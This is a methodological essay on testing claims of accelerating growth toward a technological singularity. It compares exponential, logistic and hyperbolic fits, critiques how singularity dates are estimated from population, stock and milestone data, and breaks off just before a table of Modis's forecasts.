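# Testing whether information, novelty and complexity are growing toward a singularity

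## What is claimed and what would count as a test

The law of accelerating returns is the best-known version of an old idea that life and technology have been developing faster and faster, and that this acceleration is leading to some kind of break. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil set out the law in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He treats biological evolution and technology as one continuous process, and argues that each stage produces more capable methods, which the next stage uses, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. As the process becomes more effective, it also attracts more resources, which makes the growth rate itself increase. He estimates that the rate of "paradigm shifts" (fundamental changes of method) doubles about every ten years, and that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace.

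Kurzweil defines the Singularity as technological change so fast and deep that it ruptures human history. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects an AI that can do everything a human can by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) also defends the general thesis. It treats a technological singularity as the continuation of a rise in complexity that has been accelerating since evolution began, though it regards endless acceleration as an idealization.

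The idea is much older than Kurzweil. The historian Henry Adams wrote a chapter called *A Law of Acceleration* in 1904. As Fisher and Severini recount in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Adams reasoned from the doubling of coal output and later forecast that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1947 the French philosopher François Meyer proposed a law of evolutionary acceleration, which says that the major steps of evolution come at ever shorter intervals. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted world population with a curve that becomes infinite in November 2026. *The dynamics of long-term growth* (Meyer and Vallee, 1975) argued that power, speed, typesetting and other technical capacities had grown faster than exponentially.

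The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term "technological singularity" in the 1980s and 1990s. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) describes it as the arrival of creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans, rather than as a point on a fitted curve, though he assumes that computing will keep improving exponentially for a few more decades.

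### Four claims

Arguments of this kind often treat four separate claims as one: that growth accelerates, that it follows one stable mathematical law, that the law yields a date, and that the date marks a real event. Each claim needs its own evidence, and one can accept the first and reject the rest.

Acceleration can mean that yearly increases get larger, which is true of any quantity growing at a constant 2% a year. The more interesting claim is that the percentage rate itself rises. A long record in which that rate stays flat or falls would count against this claim. So would evidence that the apparent rise comes from how people compiled the record, for example because they knew more about recent events than distant ones.

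A stable law requires one formula, with the same constants, to fit both the early and the late parts of the record. A rising rate alone doesn't show this, because the rate could have risen in a few jumps separated by long periods of steady growth, and no single law would hold across the jumps. It would count against a stable law if the constants changed when an analyst fitted the formula to different stretches of the same data, or if the formula failed a hindcast, in which the analyst fits it to data up to some past year and checks it against later data.

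The law gives a date only if its curve reaches infinity at a finite time. If a curve that never does so fits the record equally well, the record doesn't establish a date. The claim is also weakened if the estimated date keeps moving later as new data come in, or if its margin of error is several centuries wide.

The claim that something will happen on the date is the hardest to make precise. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings of "singularity" and finds few people, if any, who expect literally infinite progress. Growth must therefore depart from the curve before it reaches infinity, and writers disagree about what will happen instead. Kurzweil expects enormously faster technological change. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, interprets a date of the same kind as an inflection point, after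 which development begins a long slowdown. Meyer and Vallee, in Sandberg's summary, thought the growth would end in either some form of "soft regulation" or a catastrophe. With such different predictions, almost any course of events near the date will look like confirmation. The claim becomes testable when its author names the event in advance and says how many years either side of the date are allowed. If the event does not occur in that window, the claim is wrong.

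Vinge's version needs different evidence. Sandberg judges that historical growth data probably can't support or refute an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines in a runaway loop. Likewise, even if superhuman machines arrived in the exact year that some population curve singles out, that would seem to be weak evidence that the curve was a law.

### The growth curves

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. It follows dy/dt = s·y, where y is the quantity, t is time and s is the growth rate. The solution is y = y₀·e^(st), where y₀ is the starting level. The doubling time is constant at ln 2/s, which is about 35 years for growth of 2% a year. The quantity eventually exceeds any given number, but it is finite at every date.

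Logistic growth follows the equation dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K), where K is a ceiling. While y is far below K, the term in parentheses is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential, with growth rate r. Yearly increments are largest when y reaches half of K, and after that the curve flattens toward the ceiling. Sandberg gives the example of scientific knowledge in a universe with a finite number of useful facts, where each discovery leaves fewer to find.

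Hyperbolic growth follows y = C/(t* − t), where C sets the scale and t* is the singularity date, when the denominator reaches zero. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2024) defines this kind of mathematical singularity in the usual way, as a function growing without limit as t approaches a finite t*.

The table compares the three, with constants chosen so that each curve starts at 1 and reaches 2 in year 50.

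| Year | Exponential, 2^(t/50) | Logistic, ceiling of 10 | Hyperbolic, 100/(100 − t) | Years until the hyperbola next doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 25 | 1.41 | 1.43 | 1.33 | 37.5 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 25 |
| 75 | 2.83 | 2.73 | 4 | 12.5 |
| 90 | 3.48 | 3.24 | 10 | 5 |
| 99 | 3.94 | 3.56 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 4 | 3.6 | infinite | – |
| 200 | 16 | 7.4 | no meaningful value | – |

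In year 25 the highest and lowest of the three values differ by about 7%, which is less than the uncertainty in most estimates of ancient populations or economies. Someone in year 50 with imperfect records would have little chance of telling which curve they were on. By year 90 the hyperbola is clearly separate from the exponential and the logistic, which are still close together.

In the last column, the doubling time under C/(t* − t) is always half the time remaining. This is because y doubles when the denominator halves, and the denominator is the number of years left until t*. With 100 years to go, the next doubling takes 50 years, the one after that 25, then 12.5. The series 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … adds up to 100, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. An exponential takes the same number of years for every doubling, so it completes only finitely many in any finite time. The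 rule also gives a quick check on any proposed date. If a quantity is on a hyperbola that ends in 20 years, it should double within the next 10.

A single equation covers the exponential and the hyperbola, along with everything in between:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, s·y^B. The scale exponent B therefore measures how strongly this rate depends on the current level of y. At B = 0 the rate is constant and growth is exponential. At B = 0.5 a doubling of y raises the growth rate by about 41%. At B = 1 the growth rate doubles whenever y doubles, and the solution is the hyperbola C/(t* − t), with C = 1/s. If B is negative, the growth rate falls as y rises.

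A value of 1 has some theoretical basis. It means that the yearly increase is proportional to y², and *Hominid evolution* (2010) shows that this assumption leads directly to von Foerster's population formula. Bellina and colleagues derive the square from encounters between pairs of individuals, since N individuals can form about N²/2 pairs.

Any B above zero produces a singularity. The waiting time is 1/(g·B), where g is the present growth rate. For something now growing at 2% a year, the wait is 50 years if B is 1, 100 years if B is 0.5, and 500 years if B is 0.1. Weak evidence about B therefore leaves the date uncertain, even when B is clearly positive.

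### Kurzweil's exponential

Kurzweil calls his curve exponential, but an exponential has no singularity. Korotayev makes this complaint at length and argues that Kurzweil's own chart of historical milestones follows a hyperbola. Kurzweil's 2001 essay is a little more careful than the complaint suggests. He concedes there that, mathematically, growth rates stay finite and nothing ruptures, and that the explosion is only how things look to present-day humans. But in the same essay he explains the mathematical term "singularity" as what happens when a constant is divided by a number approaching zero, which describes a hyperbola.

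Exponential growth is enough to produce his figure of 20,000 years of progress. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, and we count each of the century's ten decades at the rate reached at its end, the total is 20,460 years.

He also describes "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Sandberg gives the underlying model, in which knowledge grows at a rate proportional to existing knowledge multiplied by the resources devoted to computing, and those resources grow exponentially on their own. The resulting curve is superexponential because its percentage growth rate keeps rising, but it is finite at every date. So even this stronger form of acceleration doesn't imply a singularity date. Sandberg objects that the model leaves out an obvious feedback, since more knowledge should also make society richer and so increase the resources for computing.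 With that feedback added, the model reaches infinity at a finite time. Whether there is a mathematical singularity therefore depends on one modelling assumption, and Kurzweil's verbal statement of the law doesn't settle it.

An exponential can still give a date if someone picks a threshold and calculates when the curve will cross it. Kurzweil pairs his date of 2045 with such a threshold, a billionfold multiplication of human intelligence. If a quantity doubles every year, raising the threshold a thousandfold delays the date by about ten years, and nothing in the curve makes one threshold more natural than another.

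The hyperbola does have a special date, but its infinity is also partly a product of the mathematics. Bellina and colleagues point out that the infinity appears only when the model treats time as continuous. A model that advances in steps, one generation or one invention at a time, may grow explosively and still have a finite value after every step. Sandberg doesn't regard the infinity as a reason to discard a model. Newton's theory of gravity also contains singularities, and physicists take them to mark where the theory stops applying. On this view, a hyperbola could describe several thousand years of growth well and fail shortly before t*. I find no conflict between the two points, because both allow the hyperbola to fit the earlier data and remove the reason to expect anything infinite.

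### Choosing what to count

All of these formulas need a number y. Information, novelty and complexity are not yet numbers, so anyone testing a claim about them must first decide what to measure.

In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil (2004) claims that "order" increases, and defines order as how well information fits a purpose. Doubling the size of a file of radiation readings from space adds data but no deeper order. A better solution to a problem may need less data, and a scientific theory that unifies several others reduces complexity while increasing order. Kurzweil offers no general unit for order, so tests of the law have to use substitutes such as bits stored or computing speed per dollar. A defender can therefore blame a failed test on a poor substitute, and a successful test may show only that the substitute grew.

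Whether novelty appears to grow exponentially can depend on how it is measured. Bellina and colleagues show that the number of US patents has grown exponentially since about 1900 (B = 0). The number of distinct technology codes, the categories to which patents belong, grew linearly until 1980 (B = −1), so its percentage growth rate fell. Sandberg reports a similar split in science under the name of Rescher's law: the total number of first-rate findings rises only with the logarithm of investment, so exponentially growing budgets produce them at a constant rate, while lesser findings may grow as fast as the budgets.

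One proposed measure of complexity, from the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, is the energy that flows through a system each second per gram of its mass. His figures, reproduced in *La «course à la puissance»* (Varenne and Crétot, 2025), are about 2 ergs per second per gram for the Sun, 20,000 for the human body, 150,000 for the brain and 500,000 for modern society. The figure for society divides all the power that humanity uses by the mass of human bodies alone, although much of that power runs through engines, furnaces and buildings. Including their mass would lower society's figure, possibly below the brain's, and I see no strong reason to leave it out.

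The same list of events can be plotted as a rate or as a running total. If milestones occur at a rate of C/(t* − t), their total grows only as the logarithm of 1/(t* − t), so each tenfold cut in the time remaining adds the same number of milestones. A graph of the rate shoots upward, while a graph of the total barely bends. For world population, by contrast, the level itself followed the hyperbola. Bellina and colleagues criticise earlier work for treating the two patterns as the product of one process.

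The most serious problem is changing the measure after the data have come in. World population stopped following its hyperbola in the later twentieth century. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* suggests that the hyperbolic growth may have shifted to "human potential", which it admits is difficult to quantify, and proposes productivity indices to track the technological side. That might be true, but it would not make the original law correct, because that law was about the number of people. The new claim becomes testable only once someone fixes an index and a formula and then waits for data that played no part in choosing them.

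## How growth curves are fitted and how a singularity date is read from them

To estimate a singularity date, an analyst picks a formula for growth, finds the constants that best fit it to the data, and reads off the year in which the fitted curve becomes infinite. Each step involves a choice, and a bad choice can produce a date that depends little on the data.

### Choosing the formula

Most analysts start from the power-law equation in the previous section, in which y grows at a rate proportional to y^(1+B). Any B above zero leads to a singularity, so an analyst who fits only this equation will predict a singularity date from any sign of acceleration.

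*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows how the choice of growth equation determines whether a curve has a singularity. If y grows at a rate f(y), the time it needs to climb from its present level y₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/f(y) from y₀ to infinity, which adds up the time spent on each small gain. There is a singularity only if this total is finite. For f(y) = y·log y it is infinite, even though the percentage growth rate, log y, keeps rising. In that case y grows as a double exponential, the curve Kurzweil also describes.

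The hyperbola in the previous section took 50, 25 and 12.5 years for its first three doublings. If the growth rate is proportional to y·log y, the doublings can take 50, 29, 21 and 16 years, and the total time grows without limit as the doublings continue. But after two doublings the two curves are only four years apart, so we can't tell from a short record which formula is right.

### Fitting an invented series

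The five values below come from the hyperbola 1000/(200 − t), with errors of up to 4% added. The true singularity date is therefore year 200.

| Year | y | 1/y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 0.208 |
| 40 | 6.5 | 0.154 |
| 80 | 8.3 | 0.120 |
| 120 | 12.0 | 0.083 |
| 160 | 26.0 | 0.038 |

The simplest method is to plot 1/y against time. If y = C/(t* − t), then 1/y = (t* − t)/C, a straight line that falls to zero at t*. An exponential on the same graph flattens out and never reaches zero. Least squares, the usual way to fit a line, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances from the points. Here it gives 1/y = 0.2029 − 0.001026t, which reaches zero in year 198.

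*Unified Growth Theory Contradicted by the Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Growth* (2016) recommends this plot because even small departures from a straight line are easy to see. On an ordinary graph, a hyperbola seems to have a slow part and a fast part, which can lead people to look for a cause of the "takeoff" between them. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015) applied the method to population. Yakovenko (2025) did the same in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, and the line in that paper reaches zero in 2030.

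With this method, a given percentage error in y matters most at the start of the series, where historical data are usually worst, because small values of y have large reciprocals. Raising the first value by 8%, from 4.8 to 5.2, moves the date from 198 to 204. Lowering the last by 8%, from 26 to 24, moves it only to 200.

The 1/y plot also assumes that B is exactly 1. A log-log plot drops that assumption. The general solution of the power-law equation is y = C/(t* − t)^α, where the exponent α equals 1/B. Taking logarithms gives log y = log C − α·log(t* − t), so a plot of log y against log(t* − t) is a straight line with slope −α. The catch is that nobody can draw this plot without first choosing t*. The analyst has to assume a date, or try many and keep the one with the best fit. For the invented series, five candidate dates give these results:

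| Assumed t* | Exponent α | Implied B | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.75 | 1.34 | 0.994 |
| 190 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.997 |
| 200 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.997 |
| 220 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 0.993 |
| 240 | 1.49 | 0.67 | 0.989 |

The best-fitting date is near 193, but dates across a sixty-year range give almost as good a line. A later date t* can be offset by a larger exponent α, because the curve's percentage growth rate, α/(t* − t), stays roughly the same when both increase. Yakovenko therefore considers log-log plots suitable for finding the exponent but not the date.

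A search for t* can also return a date when the data show no sign of a singularity. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking essay from February 2026, fitted a hyperbola plus a constant to five measures of AI progress. A straight line fitted four of the five best. A hyperbola is almost straight when t* is very distant, so for those four the search returned the latest date it allowed. The essay's date in 2034 depends entirely on the fifth measure, a count of research papers about "emergent" behaviour.

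### Johansen and Sornette's critical time

Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, tried to date a singularity using United Nations estimates of world population from year 0 to 1998, estimates of world output over the same period, and six stock indices, including a version of the Dow Jones extended back to 1790. All of these series curved upward on a graph with a logarithmic vertical scale, where exponential growth would be a straight line.

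A direct search for t* failed, because many combinations of constants fitted about equally well. They therefore fixed t* at round dates between 2030 and 2060 and made log-log plots. For the world stock index, assumed dates of 2040, 2050 and 2060 gave exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, the same trade-off as in the invented series. (Yakovenko quotes these three exponents as results for world population at 2030, 2040 and 2050, but the original table covers only stock indices.) When Johansen and Sornette left t* free, population gave 2078 with an exponent of 1.9, the Dow gave 2068 and the S&P 2067. They judged these dates unreliable and turned to a more elaborate formula:

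y = A + B₁(t* − t)^β + C₁(t* − t)^β · cos(ω·ln(t* − t) + φ)

The first two terms are a power law plus a constant, and β is negative for population (β = −α). The cosine adds "log-periodic" oscillations, whose cycles shorten by a constant factor, e^(2π/ω), as t* approaches. This factor was about 2.7 for population, so a peak 270 years before t* would be followed by peaks 100 and 37 years before it. Physicists have found such patterns in models of fracture and black-hole formation. The hope was that the oscillations would narrow the estimate of t*, since their spacing also depends on it.

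For population, the best version of this formula had a t* of 2056 and cut the typical error from 0.111 to 0.030. It has seven constants (A, B₁, C₁, β, t*, ω and φ), fitted to 18 or 19 data points. The paper argues that A, B₁ and C₁ shouldn't count because they follow from linear equations once the others are set, and that φ shouldn't count because it only sets a unit. That doesn't seem right, because both constants of a straight line also come from linear equations and still use up two data points. Even so, the improvement is probably larger than three extra constants would achieve by chance if the errors were independent. This is good evidence that population fluctuated around the trend, but much weaker evidence that the fluctuations were log-periodic.

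To check how stable the date was, the authors refitted the formula to eight versions of the population data. Five of these begin in year 0 and differ only in where they stop:

| Data end in | Points | t* | Exponent | Years from end of data to t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 15 | 2034 | 1.20 | 64 |
| 1980 | 16 | 2043 | 1.25 | 63 |
| 1990 | 17 | 2043 | 1.24 | 53 |
| 1998 | 18 | 2056 | 1.39 | 58 |
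| 1999 | 19 | 2062 | 1.46 | 62 |

As the end of the data moved about thirty years later, the estimated singularity date moved 28 years later, so the time remaining hardly changed. The published estimate of 2052 ± 10 covers seven of the eight versions of the dataset, all but the one ending in 1970. The ± 10 is therefore the spread of estimates from heavily overlapping datasets, and it doesn't measure the probability that the true date falls within that range.

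The economic evidence for the same date is weaker than it looks. For world output, Johansen and Sornette only showed that assumed dates of 2040, 2050 and 2060 all fit reasonably well. They also fitted the *logarithm* of output and of the stock indices. A hyperbola in the logarithm means much faster growth than a hyperbola in the quantity itself, so similar exponents for stocks and population don't indicate a shared law. For the Dow, they used a formula with nine constants and kept only solutions whose constants fell within ranges suggested by earlier work on crashes. The three best solutions had t* at 2053, 2046 and 2067, with typical errors of 0.23582, 0.23584 and 0.23644. These errors differ by less than 0.3%, which is a poor reason to prefer one date over another.

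Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, found that t* is one of the constants that such fits determine worst. They generated 1,000 artificial series from a log-periodic formula plus serially correlated noise like that in Hong Kong's stock index before the 1987 crash. Averaged over all the series, the estimated date was accurate about 60 trading days ahead. For a single series, the estimate's standard deviation was about half the time remaining until the singularity, so the 95% range ran from the present day to twice that time ahead. History gives us only one series, and unlike in these simulations, we don't know that the formula is true for population.

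*A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (2011) made the fitting more dependable with a method that fixes each candidate t* in turn, finds the best values of the other constants, and plots the resulting error. The plot shows competing dates that a single search would miss. The method doesn't add information to the data, so a flat error curve still means that the date is uncertain.

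The population formula has since failed as a forecast. With the published constants, it gives between 12 and 13 billion people for 2023, but the actual figure in Yakovenko's data is 8.06 billion. Johansen and Sornette already knew that the population growth rate had peaked around 1970. They interpreted the slowdown as a sign that humanity was entering the transition, since real systems smooth out a mathematical singularity before reaching it. But then faster growth and slower growth both support the theory, and they set no limit on how early or how large the departure from the formula could be.

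### Why a good fit can mislead

A high R² is easy to get when data span many orders of magnitude. If a series rises a millionfold, with its points evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, a curve that typically misses by a factor of two still has an R² of 0.97, because the misses are small compared with the total rise. The same misses on a series that rises a hundredfold give an R² of 0.73. An R² of 0.97 may therefore reflect how far the series rises more than how well the curve fits. R² is higher still when a formula has as many constants as there are data points. One of the five series in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* has two points and is fitted with two constants, so every candidate date fits it perfectly.

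The growth curves start out so alike that the wrong one can fit early data very well. An exponential fitted to the first four points of the invented series has an R² of 0.994, but it predicts 15.8 for year 160, when the actual value is 26. If a quantity follows a logistic curve with a ceiling 100 times its initial size, its growth rate has fallen by only 1% by the time it has doubled, and no historical record is accurate enough to show that. Ord notes that a hyperbola may also turn out to be the beginning of an S-curve. *Crashes as Critical Points*, an earlier study of stock-market crashes, acknowledges that a power law is hard to tell from an exponential in a few years of noisy prices, and gives this as the reason for relying on log-periodic formulas.

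Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculated how much data an ideal observer would need to tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. In their model, improvements arrive at random moments, and the observer knows the starting rate and how strong the acceleration would be (B). If each improvement is 10% and B is 0.39, their formula implies that the observer needs about 30 improvements for a 5% error rate. By then, about two-thirds of the expected time to the singularity has passed. Real observers need more improvements because they know neither the starting rate nor B.

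Serial correlation makes least-squares error bars too narrow, because the usual formula assumes that errors are independent. Historical errors tend to persist. Johansen and Sornette say that population figures for past centuries come from statistical models, so an error in one century will usually carry over into the next. If each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous one, 100 observations estimate an average about as precisely as five independent ones, and the usual standard error is less than a quarter of its correct size.

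Running totals create the same problem. *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* explains that if one week's case count is ten too high, every later total is also ten too high. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* compared published estimates of how many people each patient infected. The typical confidence interval was about 85% narrower in models that used cumulative counts than in models that used counts for separate periods, although adding up the counts adds no information. Fitting a curve to a running total of milestones or patents can produce the same false precision.

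A claim that growth has been "roughly hyperbolic" can't be rejected until someone specifies how far the data may stray from the curve, because any discrepancy can otherwise be called noise. Suppose output in some year is 40% above the fitted hyperbola. If errors are independent and typically 10%, a miss this large should happen less than once in 10,000 observations, so it is strong evidence against the model. If instead a random shock of about 10% hits output each century and the shocks accumulate, a gap of 40% is ordinary after sixteen centuries. The curve and the data are the same in both cases, so whether the gap counts against the model depends on the assumption about errors.

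Stating the random process also shows how uncertain the date would be even if the law were true. Suppose each improvement doubles capability and B is known to be exactly 0.39. In the model of Li and colleagues, the 90% range for the remaining time then runs from about half to 1.7 times its expected length, whether that length is five years or 50. Uncertainty about B makes the date much more uncertain. If values just above zero are possible, the expected waiting time is infinite, even though every such value eventually leads to a singularity.

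### A fair test

These problems suggest a procedure that an analyst could write down before seeing any results:

1. Fix the data. Name the source, the first and last year, and whether the test concerns the quantity or its logarithm. Don't change the measure afterwards.
2. Fit rival curves to the same data: an exponential, a logistic, a power law with B left free, a superexponential curve with no singularity, and steady growth with one or two jumps in the rate. Measure the errors of all of them on the same scale. If one curve is fitted to logarithms and another to raw values, their errors aren't comparable. Penalize each extra constant.
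3. State the error process, including how errors persist. Generate artificial series from the fitted model, refit them, and see how widely t* scatters.
4. Report how well every candidate date fits. If the best t* lies at the edge of the search range, or if B = 0 fits about as well, the data don't yield a date.
5. Run a hindcast. In the invented series, a 1/y line through the first four points predicts 25.4 for year 160 and the exponential predicts 15.8. The actual value of 26 clearly favours the hyperbola. One success on five points is still thin evidence, so repeat the test from several cut-off years and check whether t* keeps moving later.
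6. Name the observation that would count as failure, and choose one that comes well before t*. The line fitted to all five invented points implies about 52 in year 179, while the exponential implies about 26. An analyst could announce in year 160 that any value below 40 in year 179 will sink the hyperbola, without waiting to see what happens in year 198.

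## Lists of milestones from the Big Bang to the internet

The longest records used to look for a singularity are lists of milestones such as the origin of life, the first stone tools and the invention of printing. These lists contain dates but no measured quantity, so analysts have to work out a growth rate from the gaps between the dates. If the gaps shrink, milestones are becoming more frequent.

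### Modis's list

Much of the later work relies on a list compiled by the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis. For *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) gathered 13 lists with a total of 302 dates. They included the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", timelines from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, a list by the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer, and one by Modis himself. He merged the lists because they often disagreed, placing the Big Bang anywhere from 13 to 20 billion years ago, for example. He sorted the dates into bins that get wider further back in time, choosing the widths so that each bin contained one cluster. He then used the peaks of the clusters to date 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to a joint milestone for the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dates to 1995.

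Merging the lists produced some odd dates. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs appears about 55 million years ago, more than 10 million years too late, because its date is an average over a cluster that also contains the first primates. The sources are also not fully independent, as Modis (2012) acknowledges in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. Boyer's list came without dates, so Modis added them, and he relied heavily on the other sources both for those dates and for his own list.

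Modis wanted to know how much complexity each milestone had added. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and then assumed that all canonical milestones are equally important. This gives

ΔC = I/ΔT

where ΔC is the complexity added, I is the common importance and ΔT is the gap to the next milestone.

For example, Modis dates a joint milestone for nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA to 1950, 45 years before the next milestone, the internet in 1995. In his units I is about 1, so the 1950 milestone added 1/45, or 0.022. The origin of life came about 2 billion years before the next milestone, so it added only 0.0000000005. By this measure, the 1950 milestone added over 40 million times as much complexity as the origin of life.

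The formula calculates a milestone's complexity only from how soon the next one follows, which works as a measure only if the milestones are equally important. Modis argues that they roughly are, because he kept only the largest. The assumption is fairly harmless for showing that the gaps shrink, because complexity per milestone rises more than a hundred-million-fold over the list and an error of a factor of two would hardly show. But an error of that size is enough to create or hide a recent slowdown, and Modis's main conclusion is that a slowdown has begun.

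### The exponential and the logistic

Modis fitted two curves to the milestones, with each milestone's number in the list on the horizontal axis instead of its year. In the exponential curve, the gap between milestones shrinks by a factor of about 2.1 each time. The gaps after the internet are 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years, and the infinite series adds up to about 25 years. A curve that is exponential in milestone number therefore has a singularity in calendar time. It is the hyperbola from the earlier sections plotted on a different axis, which may partly explain why people disagree about whether to call the same points exponential or hyperbolic.

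The other curve follows the growth rate of a logistic, which is bell-shaped. The complexity added per milestone rises to a peak at about 1990 and then falls, so the gaps between milestones grow longer again. Since the bell is symmetric, Modis concluded that the universe is about halfway through its life, with another 15 billion years to go. I don't think we can use dates from the twentieth century to predict when the universe will end, which is a reason to distrust the second half of the curve.

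Modis preferred the logistic because it had a confidence level of 70%, against 30% for the exponential. A level of 30% means that if the exponential were true and the error bars were right, 30% of datasets would fit it at least as badly as this one. Both curves are therefore acceptable fits, and the levels are not the probabilities that each curve is true.

The last gap, between the milestones of 1950 and 1995, is the clearest sign of a bend. With the published constants, the exponential implies a gap of 29 years and the logistic 42, while the actual gap in the list is 45. But Modis added his own list partly because the other sources neglected the twentieth century, so these dates are largely his judgment. He also couldn't estimate their errors from the spread between sources, so he arbitrarily gave them the average error of the other milestones.

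When Modis applied his method to a different list, 13 "critical transitions" chosen by Richard Coren, the peak fell around 1860 rather than 1990. He calls the agreement between the two dates exceptionally good, though he adds that it must be fortuitous. A gap of 130 years is tiny on a scale of billions of years, but it matters a great deal to the question of whether change is slowing down now.

### Kurzweil, Panov and the hyperbola

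Kurzweil used Modis's milestones, except the Big Bang, in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He plotted the time to the next event against the time before the present, both on logarithmic scales, and the points fell close to a straight line. Such a line implies that the gaps shrink to zero at the present, because time is measured back from the present. The line therefore can't be the source of his date of 2045.

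Korotayev instead plotted the inverse of each gap, which is the number of milestones per year, and searched for the t* that gave the best fit. For the Modis–Kurzweil list he found

rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

with an R² of 0.9989. He had left the exponent of (2029 − t) free, and it came out at 1.003, almost exactly the 1 of a simple hyperbola. An exponential in calendar time has an R² of only 0.28 on the same points, according to a slide presentation by Korotayev, *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*. The constant 2.054 means that each gap takes up slightly less than half of the time remaining until 2029.

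Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, compiled a separate list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. Korotayev's method gives almost the same curve for it, 1.886/(2027 − t), with an R² of 0.9991. The 2027 date also matches the one von Foerster's group had found for world population.

Korotayev says he seriously doubted both lists until he saw this agreement, and he argues at length that they are independent. Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, and neither knew of the other's project. No source appears in both bibliographies. Modis relied on works in English, while 27 of Panov's 30 references were in Russian, nine of them translations. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date in both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov seven, and few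 of them match.

This is good evidence that neither man copied the other, but weaker evidence that they both detected a law of nature, because they shared a scientific picture of the past. Geologists in Moscow and California use the same time scale, and five of Panov's revolutions are the beginnings of standard geological eras or periods, such as the Mesozoic and the Quaternary.

The high R² values add little evidence. In the Modis–Kurzweil list, each gap covers between a third and three-quarters of the time then remaining until 2029. This is a lot of scatter, but the dates span eight orders of magnitude, and any list with gaps within those proportions would have an R² above 0.99. Fixing t* at 2000 or 2060 still gives an R² of about 0.9986. Because such different dates fit almost equally well, it is mostly luck that the two lists gave dates only two years apart, and Korotayev also warns against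 taking the match too seriously.

The later paper *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) applied the same method to the early universe, where milestones become rarer as time passes, and got an R² of 0.999996. Korotayev concedes that this correlation "seems too good" and follows from the definition of the rate. If the universe is far older at each event than at the one before, the gap between the two events almost equals the universe's age at the later one. The rate, which is one divided by the gap, is then almost one divided by that age, whatever the events are. The effect is milder in the lists for life on Earth, where neighbouring dates are much closer together in relative terms, but it still inflates the fit. A high R² also can't rule out that the shrinking gaps come from the way people make lists.

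Panov's own method gave a different date. He assumed that the time remaining until the singularity shrinks by a constant factor with each revolution:

tₙ = t* − T/αⁿ

Here tₙ is the date of revolution n, T is the 4 billion years since life began, and α is the factor. The best fit had α = 2.67 and t* = 2004. In Korotayev's slides, applying the same formula to human history alone, starting in the Middle Palaeolithic, gives t* = 2064. Panov's date therefore shifts by 23 years depending on the method and by 60 years depending on the starting point.

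In *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, Panov (2005) also extended his formula backwards to estimate that the chemical evolution that led to life took 5 to 7 billion years. The Earth was only about half a billion years old when life appeared on it, so most of that chemistry would have had to happen elsewhere. Panov accepts this and proposes that the products of this chemistry spread between the stars. A simpler explanation is that the formula doesn't hold before its first data point, in which case it could also fail after its last.

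### Takeoff or slowdown

Unlike Kurzweil, Modis and Korotayev both expect a slowdown, but they fit incompatible curves to nearly the same dates. Modis's curve has already begun to flatten by the 1990s. Korotayev's hyperbola fits with an R² of 0.9989 but never flattens, so his evidence for a slowdown has to come from something other than the curve.

Most of the evidence for a slowdown comes from world population, which stopped following a hyperbolic curve in the early 1970s, and from studies that report slower economic and technological growth since then. Korotayev infers that the pace of milestones has also begun to fall, decades before the singularity date given by the fitted curve.

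The end of hyperbolic population growth doesn't by itself imply that milestones are becoming rarer. Korotayev cites calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that world population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between one revolution and the next in human history. While population followed a hyperbola, the rate of milestones was therefore proportional both to the number of people and to their percentage growth rate. Since then, population has kept growing while its growth rate has fallen. If the rate of milestones depends on the number of people, Korotayev's constants imply that 8 billion people should produce a milestone about every 14 years, and the pace should level off when population does. If it depends on the growth rate, the next milestone should come only after population has multiplied by another 2.5 or so, which would take about a century at today's rate of just under 1% a year.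 Data from before 1970 can't be used to distinguish between these two possibilities.

### Modis's forecasts and their record

Unusually, Modis published dates that people could check. The table compares his forecasts with his later count. I calculated the dates in the hyperbola column from Korotayev's formula, though Korotayev doesn't expect the curve to continue.

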